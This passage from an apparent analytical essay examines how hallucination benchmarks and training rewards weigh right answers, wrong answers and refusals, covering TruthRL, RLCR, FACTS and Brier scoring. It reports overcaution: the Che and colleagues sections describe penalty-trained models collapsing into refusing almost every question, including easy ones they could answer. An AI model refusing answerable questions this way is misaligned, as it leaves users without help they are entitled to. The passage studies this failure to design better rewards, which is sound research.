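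Xia and colleagues also list blocking all answers on a subject where none of their trained versions had a positive score as an option. Their final entry used a simpler selection, because elaborate combinations did well on the team's own questions but worse on the contest's.

For conversations of several questions, the benchmark has a rule that makes refusing costly. Two wrong or missing answers in a row end the conversation, and all the remaining questions count as missing. Suppose a system has just missed a question and expects to earn V more points if the conversation continues. Refusing again earns nothing. Answering earns 1 + V with probability q and loses 1 point otherwise, so it pays when

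q > 1/(2 + V)

If V is 1, the threshold is 33% instead of 50%. The silent program still scores 0, but the chance to gain more later in the conversation favours taking more risks. The rule also resembles how users behave, since few people keep questioning a device that never answers.

This kind of scoring doesn't always lead to heavy refusal. According to *KERAG* (2025), the winners of the previous year's contest, which used CRAG's text questions, got 40% to 65% right and about 20% wrong. A system that can answer more of the questions has less to gain from refusing.

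### Cautious candidates in exams

A penalised exam score also rewards willingness to risk losing marks. Suppose each question has five options, a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses a quarter of a point, so answering raises the expected score when a candidate is more than 20% sure. A candidate who is 60% sure of each of 20 answers, but leaves them blank for fear of the penalty, gives up an average of 10 points (12 right answers minus a quarter-point for each of 8 wrong ones). A bolder candidate with the same knowledge would gain those points on average by answering.

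Budescu and Bar-Hillel (1993), in *To Guess or Not to Guess*, examined whether candidates should ever leave a blank under the usual correction for guessing. A candidate who wants the highest average score has no reason to, because the most likely of n options must have a probability of at least 1/n, and at 1/n answering has the same expected score as leaving a blank. Candidates who do abstain are therefore either misjudging their chances or pursuing some other goal. Budescu and Bar-Hillel preferred to count only right answers, because the result then depends less on each candidate's motives and judgement.

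Coffman and Klinowski (2020), in *The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap in test scores*, studied what happened when Chile stopped deducting points for wrong answers in its national university entrance exam. Women had skipped more questions than men under the penalty, and that gap shrank after the change. The gap in scores also narrowed, mainly among strong candidates and in mathematics, social science and chemistry. Because women and men sat the same exams, a change in difficulty that affected both equally wouldn't explain the result. The penalised scores had reflected willingness to guess as well as knowledge.

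The main argument for keeping penalties is that guessing adds luck to the score. If a student knows 60 of 100 four-option answers and guesses the other 40, the number of lucky guesses has a standard deviation of 2.7. Knowing one more answer instead of guessing it adds only 0.75 points on average, so one standard deviation of luck is worth between three and four known answers. Leaving the 40 questions blank would remove this luck, but the penalty achieves this only if students do leave them blank. If they guess anyway, luck affects their scores as much as before, relative to the value of a known answer.

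Penalties are easier to defend for language models than for exam candidates. A chemistry examiner wants to measure knowledge of chemistry, not attitudes to risk, whereas a model's readiness to answer affects its users and can be changed by its developer. The exam results are still a reason not to read a penalised score as a measure of knowledge, since a low score may come from too much caution as well as from ignorance.

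### Using the score as a training reward

Developers can also train a model directly on the penalised score. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) did this with reinforcement learning, giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. It also trained a comparison version that got −1 for anything except a right answer.

For each question, the method samples a group of replies and makes those that receive more than the group's average reward more likely. Suppose a group contains one refusal and one false answer. In the comparison version both get −1, so training on the pair doesn't change the model. With three levels of reward, the refusal gets more than the false answer, and the model becomes more likely to refuse that question. If the group also contains enough right answers, the refusal falls below the average and the model becomes less likely to refuse.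 The same reward can therefore make refusals more likely on hard questions and less likely on easy ones.

The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over four question sets, including CRAG.

| Version | With documents: right (%) | Wrong (%) | Score (× 100) | Without documents: right (%) | Wrong (%) | Score (× 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.7 | 54.1 | −16.4 | 32.1 | 53.1 | −20.9 |
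| Rewards of 1 and −1 | 52.2 | 47.7 | 4.5 | 36.7 | 63.3 | −26.7 |
| Rewards of 1, 0 and −1 | 44.4 | 18.8 | 25.6 | 31.0 | 20.5 | 10.5 |

When documents were provided, the three-level reward cut errors by about two-thirds and raised accuracy by nearly 7 points. The two-level version almost stopped refusing. It got more answers right than the three-level version, but it scores higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer is below about 0.27.

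Part of the gain came from refusing the right questions. An older method, R-Tuning, trains a model to say "I don't know" to questions for which none of 256 sampled answers was right. With R-Tuning and no documents, another model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered 9.8% of questions correctly and 11.3% wrongly. With the three-level reward, it gave a similar share of wrong answers (12.9%) but nearly twice as many right ones (18.6%). The reward worked less well on MuSiQue, a hard set of questions that require several facts. Both models scored slightly below zero there even after training, so they would have scored higher by refusing every question.

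### How training can end in silence

The same kind of reward can also cause the drift towards refusing everything that Che and colleagues proved. To see how, suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on half of its training questions and a 20% chance on the other half, and a wrong answer loses 4.5 points. An answer to an easy question earns 0.45 points on average, and an answer to a hard one loses 3.4. The best policy is to answer only the easy half. The training can miss it in four steps:

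1. The model starts by answering almost everything and loses about 1.5 points per question on average.
2. The quickest improvement is to answer less often. If the model can't yet separate the two kinds of question well, it answers fewer easy ones too, but it saves 3.4 points on a hard question for every 0.45 it gives up on an easy one.
3. As it answers less, it has fewer chances to discover that answers to easy questions earn points. If p is the probability of answering, the strength of the learning signal is proportional to p(1 − p). That is 0.25 when p is 50%, and about 0.001 when p is 0.1%.
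4. Developers usually add a force that pulls a model back towards its original behaviour. It ought to prevent the collapse, but here it is multiplied by the same p(1 − p), so it fades too.

The proof requires three conditions: answering everything loses points on average, decisions on different questions share parameters, and the model can choose to refuse during training. If any one of these is missing, the collapse doesn't occur in the class of models that Che and colleagues analyse. For example, if each question had its own parameter, the model would learn to answer close to the correct threshold. The first condition fails in the example above when the penalty is 1, because answering everything then earns 0.1 points per question.

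Che and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using general-knowledge questions. They mixed easy and hard questions so that answering them all would lose points, and made the model's first word a choice between answering and refusing. They then tracked the model's probability of answering on 500 easy questions kept out of the training. In all three runs, the median probability started at practically 100%, fell below 1% within ten training steps, and was at most 0.002% by step 8,000.

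When Che and colleagues forced the model to answer the same questions, it was right 94% to 97% of the time, so it could still answer them correctly. In a control experiment, they removed only the rewards and penalties for the hard questions, and the median stayed at 100%, which shows that the losses on hard questions had caused the model to stop answering easy ones.

A larger model with 7 billion parameters also stopped answering within ten steps. It started answering again after roughly 6,000 steps. By step 7,900, the median probability of answering was back at 100%, but the average was only 65%, so the model was still refusing many questions. This was a single run, but it fits the theory, which describes the refusal as very long but not permanent.

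### Why TruthRL didn't collapse

Che and colleagues see no contradiction between their results and TruthRL's. TruthRL used a penalty of 1, so the scaling within each group, which can reduce a larger penalty to 1, didn't distort it. Its training questions may also have been easy enough that answering them all earned more reward than refusing. They add that a rising average reward doesn't rule out a collapse, because the average also rises during one.

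The second explanation works well for the tests with documents. Before training, Llama got 48.8% of the CRAG questions right and 43.5% wrong, so its answers already earned points on average. The explanation is less convincing for the tests without documents, where Qwen2.5-7B started with 30.6% right and 48.1% wrong. If the training questions were about as hard, answering everything would have lost points. Yet the trained model answered a third of the CRAG questions, and about three-quarters of those answers were right.

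The way the models refuse may explain the difference. In Che and colleagues' experiments, the model had to choose with its first word whether to answer or refuse. They say they haven't tested refusals in free text, where the model has no fixed point at which to decide. The experiments show that the collapse can happen, but not how often ordinary training would cause it, because they used one model family and a mixture of questions designed to meet the first condition.

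### Training confidence instead of refusals

Che and colleagues' remedy is to train the model's reported confidence and apply the threshold only when the model is in use. This can't make the model stop answering during training, because every question still produces an answer and a grade.

A model's stated confidence has to be scored separately, usually with the Brier score. This deducts the square of the gap between the stated confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A model that states 80% confidence loses 0.04 points if it is right and 0.64 if it is wrong. Its average loss is smallest when it states its true chance of being right, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule.

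*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) calls its version of this idea RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). It gives a point for a right answer and deducts the Brier loss. The table shows why the choice of formula matters. Each figure is the average reward for a model that reports its true chance of being right. The last column replaces the Brier loss with a logarithmic one, which is also a proper scoring rule.

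| Chance of being right | Brier loss only | RLCR | Right answer plus logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

With the Brier loss alone, a model gets its best score on a hard question by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. The logarithmic loss has the same fault. Under RLCR, the average reward is the square of the chance of being right, so an answer that is more likely to be right always gets a higher average reward.

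However, the gain is very small when the chance of a right answer is low. Raising that chance from 0 to 10% adds only 0.01 points. Che and colleagues therefore recommend giving more than one point for a right answer. With two points, as in their experiments, the same improvement adds 0.11 points.

In Che and colleagues' experiments, this training had the opposite effect from the penalty. The small model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions on which its confidence passed the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%. They read the confidence from the model's internal state, so they haven't shown that a percentage stated by the model would work as well.

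Damani and colleagues used a method called RLCR to train Qwen2.5-7B to write its confidence as a number. They trained it on 20,000 HotpotQA questions and removed some of the supporting paragraphs, so the model often lacked the information it needed. Ordinary training, which rewards only right answers, gave 63.0% accuracy, and RLCR gave 62.1%. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 37 percentage points after ordinary training and 3 after RLCR.

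One model trained this way could serve users with different penalties, whereas Reinforced Hesitation needs a separate model for each. But the model's confidence has to be reliable on the questions users ask. On six other sets of questions, the gap between confidence and accuracy was 21 points after RLCR, compared with 46 after ordinary training. A 21-point gap is still large enough for a 75% threshold to accept many answers with little better than an even chance of being right.

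## How should the weights be chosen, and is one number enough?

Most people who design these tests agree that a correct answer is better than no answer, and that no answer is better than a wrong one. Plain accuracy doesn't follow this order because it gives no answer and a wrong answer the same score, but any penalty above zero for wrong answers does. Claude Fable 5.1 beats Gemini 4 Carbon if a wrong answer loses a tenth of a point, and Carbon wins if a wrong answer loses ten points, so two people can agree on the order and still choose different models.

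Turning a ranking of outcomes into scores requires knowing how much risk someone will accept. Suppose a gymnast certain of silver could attempt a harder routine that will bring either gold or bronze. Knowing that she prefers gold to silver and silver to bronze doesn't tell us whether she should try it. We also need to know how likely the routine must be to succeed before she would take the chance. Similarly, if a correct answer scores 1 and a refusal 0, the penalty for a wrong answer is 4 for a user who wants an answer only when it is at least 80% likely to be right, and 1 for a user who accepts 50%.

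Kalai and colleagues call the ranking in OpenAI's December 2025 Model Spec "vague" for this reason. OpenAI has since reorganised the Spec around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, 29 October 2026). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), that value means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. A model could meet that standard by giving answers it is 30% sure of, as long as it says so, or by refusing whenever it is less than 90% sure.

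Minimising harm, another of the five values, includes considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. That supports a higher threshold where errors are more harmful, but it doesn't determine how much higher. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compares the two versions and finds them similar in philosophy and in practice. He also points out that the five values often conflict, and deciding when to refuse involves such a conflict.

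### A fixed penalty of 1

A penalty of 1 is easy to explain. As Artificial Analysis puts it, a Net Score of 0 means as many correct answers as incorrect ones. A publisher that always uses the same penalty also can't adjust it to favour a particular model.

There is a less obvious argument for it too. Suppose a publisher has no idea what confidence threshold its readers would choose, and treats every threshold t from 0 to 1 as equally likely. With marks of 1 for a right answer, t for an abstention and 0 for a wrong one, a model scores C + tA. The average value of t is a half, so the average score over all thresholds is

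C + A/2 = (1 + C − W)/2

This ranks models in the same order as C − W, so a penalty of 1 is a compromise between all the thresholds if the models' answers stay the same at each one.

However, the compromise depends on the scale. Marks of 1, 0 and −λ express the same preferences at any one threshold, but λ grows without limit as the threshold approaches 100%. The average penalty is about 3.7 for thresholds up to 99%, but it is infinite for all thresholds, so only the number of errors would affect the ranking. The first scale seems more sensible because it stops the most cautious readers from deciding the whole ranking, but choosing it is a judgement about whose preferences should count.

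A compromise penalty is of little use to a reader who needs 95% confidence. The best defense of using one is that any fixed penalty will be wrong for some readers, and they can recalculate the score with their own if the publisher also reports the shares of right and wrong answers.

### A penalty based on harm

Suppose a company uses a model to answer tax questions on a helpline. A right answer costs the company nothing. If the model refuses, a human adviser answers instead, which costs $6. Callers notice half of the wrong answers, and each of those costs $7, for the adviser and some wasted time. They act on the other half, at an average cost of $53 each. A wrong answer therefore costs $30 on average.

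The penalty is the extra cost of a wrong answer compared with a refusal, divided by the saving from a right answer compared with a refusal:

λ = (30 − 6)/(6 − 0) = 4

The model should therefore answer only when it is more than 80% sure. The table shows what the company would pay if two models did as well on its questions as they do on AA-Omniscience, and if partly correct answers went to an adviser.

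| System | Right | Wrong | Passed to an adviser | Cost per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | $720 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.6 | 4.6 | 36.8 | $359 |
| Advisers only | 0 | 0 | 100 | $600 |

Fable 5.1 has the higher accuracy, but using it would cost more than having no model at all.

The $53 cost of a wrong answer is the weak point. A company might estimate it from past complaints, but nobody has a good figure for a wrong answer about a drug dose, and the person harmed may not be the one choosing the model. The cost also varies by question, and Kalai and colleagues concede that assessing different harms is challenging.

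But a rough figure is often good enough. Carbon is cheaper than Fable 5.1 whenever a wrong answer costs more than about $9.24, so the company would choose Carbon whether the cost was $15 or $300. If callers noticed nine errors in ten instead of half, the average cost of an error would fall to $11.60 and the penalty to 0.93, and Carbon would still be cheaper. The method suits a buyer with one use in mind better than a public leaderboard, because a leaderboard's readers have many different uses.

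### Stating several penalties in the questions

An open rubric states the penalty for an error, so nobody has to guess it. Kalai and colleagues want to rewrite the main benchmarks with open rubrics instead of adding more hallucination tests, because lower scores on all the other benchmarks may outweigh a good score on even an ideal hallucination test.

Much of their case is about developers' incentives. When questions stated no scoring rule, having Gemini 3 Pro answer twice and abstain if its answers disagreed lowered its accuracy on SimpleQA from 71% to 61%, so a developer who cared about accuracy would reject this check. When the question said that errors had no penalty, the model instead used its two attempts to choose the better answer, and accuracy rose from 71% to 73%. With a stated penalty of 1, the check raised its score from 46 to 55 points per 100 questions. The other three models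 showed the same pattern.

But the check also helped when the researchers applied a penalty of 1 without stating it, raising Gemini 3 Pro's score from 43 to 52. A hidden penalty can therefore reward caution too. Stating the rule also frees developers from having to choose between a good accuracy score and a careful model.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely give a confidence threshold. A test without one is closer to ordinary use and could show whether a model can judge for itself how serious an error would be. Many models also respond weakly to a stated penalty. One argument for stating a threshold is that a company can put one in its standing instructions, even if its customers never mention one, and needs to know which models would follow it. But a test at four penalties produces four scores, and a leaderboard must still rank models by one of them or by an average.

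### Publishing the shares separately

Google's FACTS suite reports several figures for each model. One of its four tests, FACTS Parametric, has 2,104 questions about subjects that many users have asked about, and the answers can be found in Wikipedia. The researchers kept only questions that five open-weight models had all failed to answer. The table gives results from *The FACTS Leaderboard* in percent.

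| Model | Accuracy | Correct given attempted | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 57.0 | 58.2 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5 | 55.7 | 64.3 | 13.3 |
| o4-mini | 20.4 | 22.9 | 10.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0 | 49.6 | 67.6 |

o3 is 1.3 points ahead of GPT-5 on accuracy, which is within the margin of error of about 2 points on each figure. GPT-5 is 6 points ahead on correct given attempted, the share of attempted questions that a model answers correctly. Subtracting the right and unattempted shares from 100% gives about 41 wrong answers per hundred questions for o3 and about 31 for GPT-5. GPT-5 therefore overtakes o3 once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds just 0.13, which accuracy alone does not show. GPT-5 mini ranks 14th of 15 models on accuracy but 7th on correct given attempted.

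Separate figures can also show what kind of mistakes a model makes. In the suite's test on images, a reply counts as accurate only if it covers the essential facts and contradicts none of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro covered the essential facts more often than GPT-5 (67.7% vs. 59.9%), but GPT-5 avoided contradictions more often (64.7% vs. 58.8%). Their accuracy was closer, at 46.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44.1% for GPT-5.

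But readers may ignore all but the first column, and a company can advertise whichever figure makes its model look best. *The FACTS Leaderboard* recommends looking at the tests separately for "the most complete insight", but to make comparison easier it ranks models by their average accuracy on all four. GPT-5's abstentions therefore count against it in the ranking. Printing the shares of right and wrong answers side by side would make selective quotation harder. A graph of each model's score against the penalty for wrong answers would be more useful still, because it shows which readers should prefer which model.

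### Weights inside an index

Separate figures often end up in a single number anyway. In its current Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% and the non-hallucination rate 5%. In version 4, each had a weight of 6.25%, according to VentureBeat.

The penalty these percentages imply for a wrong answer differs by model, although they look like a fixed two-to-one preference for knowledge over caution. If Carbon answered one more question per hundred instead of abstaining, its index would rise by about 0.086 points if the answer was right and fall by about 0.121 if it was wrong, so the implied penalty is 0.121/0.086, or 1.4. With the equal weights of version 4, it would have been 3.3. For the weaker Claude 4.5 Haiku, using its results from the benchmark's launch, the current weights imply a penalty of only 0.7.

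Equal weights also made it more common for an extra right answer to lower a model's index. VentureBeat reports that when version 4 came out, Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the highest accuracy, 54%, and a hallucination rate of 88%. It was therefore wrong on about 40 questions in a hundred. One more right answer per hundred questions, in place of an abstention, would have raised its accuracy by 1 point and its hallucination rate by 2, lowering its index. Doubling the relative weight of accuracy makes this much rarer.

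Carbon leads Fable 5.1 on this part of the index under either set of weights. Carbon earns about 10.3 of the 15 points and Fable 5.1 about 8.4. Fable 5.1 would lead only if accuracy had more than six times the weight of the non-hallucination rate.

Artificial Analysis also publishes indexes for particular kinds of work. Its finance index gives 5% of the weight to the non-hallucination rate, as a measure of avoiding made-up figures and citations. Its strategy and operations index gives 30% to business knowledge, also measured with AA-Omniscience. These weights fit the intended use more closely, but they are still not estimates of how much harm an error does.

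Some tests of longer tasks give no credit if the agent makes a serious error. In AutomationBench-AA, which makes up 5% of the Intelligence Index, an agent carries out office work in simulated business software. Artificial Analysis gives it the percentage of objectives it completes, or zero if it breaks any guardrail, for example by changing a record it was supposed to leave alone. An agent that has completed eight of ten objectives raises its expected score by trying a ninth only if the risk of breaking a guardrail is below 11%, assuming it otherwise succeeds. With two completed, it could accept a risk of up to 33%. The same violation therefore loses more points the more objectives the agent has completed, which makes sense if a violation ruins the whole job, but not if someone can easily undo it.

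### Curves of error against the share answered

The shares describe a model at one level of caution. If the model also gives a confidence for each answer, an evaluator can show how it performs at every level. The evaluator sorts the answers from most to least confident, keeps only the first, then the first two, and so on, and plots the error rate of the kept answers against the share of questions answered. A good curve starts near zero and rises late, because the model's mistakes are among the answers it was least sure of.

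Researchers often summarise such a curve by the area under it, which is the average error rate across all shares of questions answered. A lower area is better. The area needs no chosen threshold, and it rewards a model for being less confident in the answers that are more likely to be wrong. But it can give a better score to a model that few people would want. For example, a model that gets only five of ten questions right, with its errors on its five least confident answers, scores better than one that gets nine right but is most confident about its one error.

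| Model | Error rate, one answer kept | Five kept | All ten kept | Area, errors as a share of answers | Area, errors as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 20% | 10% | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Second | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0.18 | 0.15 |

The second model is better by the usual area. The first model's error counts in all ten error rates, including the one based on a single answer, which it raises to 100%. An error in the least confident answer counts only in the rate based on all ten answers, as one in ten. In this example, an error in the most confident answer adds 29 times as much to the area as one in the least confident answer would.

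One alternative is to plot errors as a share of all ten questions instead of only those answered. The most confident error then counts ten times as much as the least confident, and the first model scores better. Someone who cares most about warning signs might still defend the original area, since the second model would let a user keep five answers with no errors. A user who needs all ten answers would prefer the first.

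You can't tell from either area which model is better for a particular user, because both average over levels of caution that the user would never choose. It may be more useful to report how many questions a model can answer within a stated error rate. The first model can answer all ten questions with a limit of 10%, but none with a limit of 5%. The second can answer five with either limit.

### Asking for a probability

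A model could also give its best answer to every question, together with the probability that it is right, and leave each user to apply a threshold. The test then has to grade the probability. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, deducts (Y − c)², where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. If the true chance of being right is q, the average loss is

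q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c² = (c − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term doesn't depend on what the model states. The first is smallest, at zero, when c equals q, so honesty pays.

The Brier score seems to have nothing to do with penalties for wrong answers, but it follows from them. Take the marks 1 for a right answer, t for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer, and suppose the model answers whenever c is greater than t. For thresholds from 0 to c it answers and earns Y. For thresholds from c to 1 it abstains and earns t. The average over all thresholds is

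cY + ∫ t dt (from c to 1) = cY + ½(1 − c²)

Since Y is either 0 or 1, Y² equals Y. Expanding the square in the following expression therefore gives the same result:

½[1 − (Y − c)²] + ½Y

Half of the score is for calibration, measured by the Brier loss, and half is for being right. Apart from scale, this is the reward that Damani and colleagues use in RLCR.

The table shows the score for an answer with a true chance of 60%.

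| Stated confidence | Score if right | Score if wrong | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 30% | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| 60% | 0.92 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 90% | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 |

A model with a 60% chance of being right does best to state 60%, because that leads to the right decision at every threshold. If it claims 90%, it also answers at thresholds between 60% and 90%, where it should abstain. If it claims 30%, it abstains at thresholds between 30% and 60%, where it should answer.

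Averaging over all thresholds replaces the choice of one penalty with a choice of how much each threshold should count. Equal weights give a user who would accept a 5% chance of being right as much influence as one who needs 95%. A publisher could instead average only the thresholds above 50%. Reporting honest probabilities would still earn the best score, but the difference between 10% and 40% confidence would no longer affect it, and some models might change places in the ranking. Averaging is still an improvement over a single penalty, because users with any threshold can use the same stated probabilities.

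### Scoring every option

Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, proposes looking at the probabilities a model gives to every possible reply, including "I don't know". Suppose two models both give the right option on a multiple-choice question a probability of 40%. The first gives 59% to wrong options and 1% to "I don't know", while the second gives 21% and 39%, so the first is much more likely to give a wrong answer.

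The Distributional Correctness Score is

(a·p − b·w)(1 − k)

where p is the probability of the right option, w the total for wrong options and k the probability of "I don't know". The weights a and b are normally both 1. The first model scores −0.19 and the second 0.12. Burns tested six language models on 12 benchmarks, and on half of the benchmarks every model scored below zero. The best model's highest score was 0.19, on a benchmark where its accuracy was 67.8%.

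The ordinary penalised score can make the same distinction. If each model picked its reply at random according to these probabilities, a penalty of 1 would give average scores of −0.19 and 0.19. Only the factor 1 − k is new, and it pulls the score further towards zero when a model is more likely to answer "I don't know".

This approach also needs weights. Burns shows that answering beats abstaining when confidence exceeds b/(a + b), which is the familiar threshold λ/(1 + λ) with λ = b/a. The formal definition requires b to be no larger than a, which would limit the threshold to 50%. But Burns also recommends b = 3 for a threshold of 75%, so the restriction is probably a mistake.

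Training a model on this score could make overconfidence worse. Suppose a model has good reason to think that one of two options is 60% likely to be right. It would score 0.04 on average if it reported 60% and 40%, but 0.20 if it reported 100% for the likelier option. The measure is therefore not a proper scoring rule. Burns says that it has a different aim, to encourage trustworthy behaviour by penalising some errors more than others. It may still be useful for examining a model that wasn't trained on it, provided the developer gives access to the probabilities.

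### If the stated confidence is wrong

Asking for probabilities helps users only if those probabilities match how often the model is right, and models often claim far more confidence than their accuracy justifies. But Han, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, found that these two models had much lower calibration errors on Humanity's Last Exam than their predecessors. A proper scoring rule also penalizes false confidence, which accuracy doesn't measure.

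The deduction can understate the loss for a particular user, though. Suppose a model gives an answer an 81% chance of being correct when the true chance is 60%. Averaged over all thresholds, the exaggeration loses half the square of 0.21, or about 0.02 points per question. But a user with a threshold of 75% would accept the answer and earn 0.60 points on average, instead of 0.75 for an abstention. That loss of 0.15 points is about seven times the average. A publisher that grades probabilities could also report the score at a few thresholds, so that users can see how many points they would lose because of the model's overconfidence.
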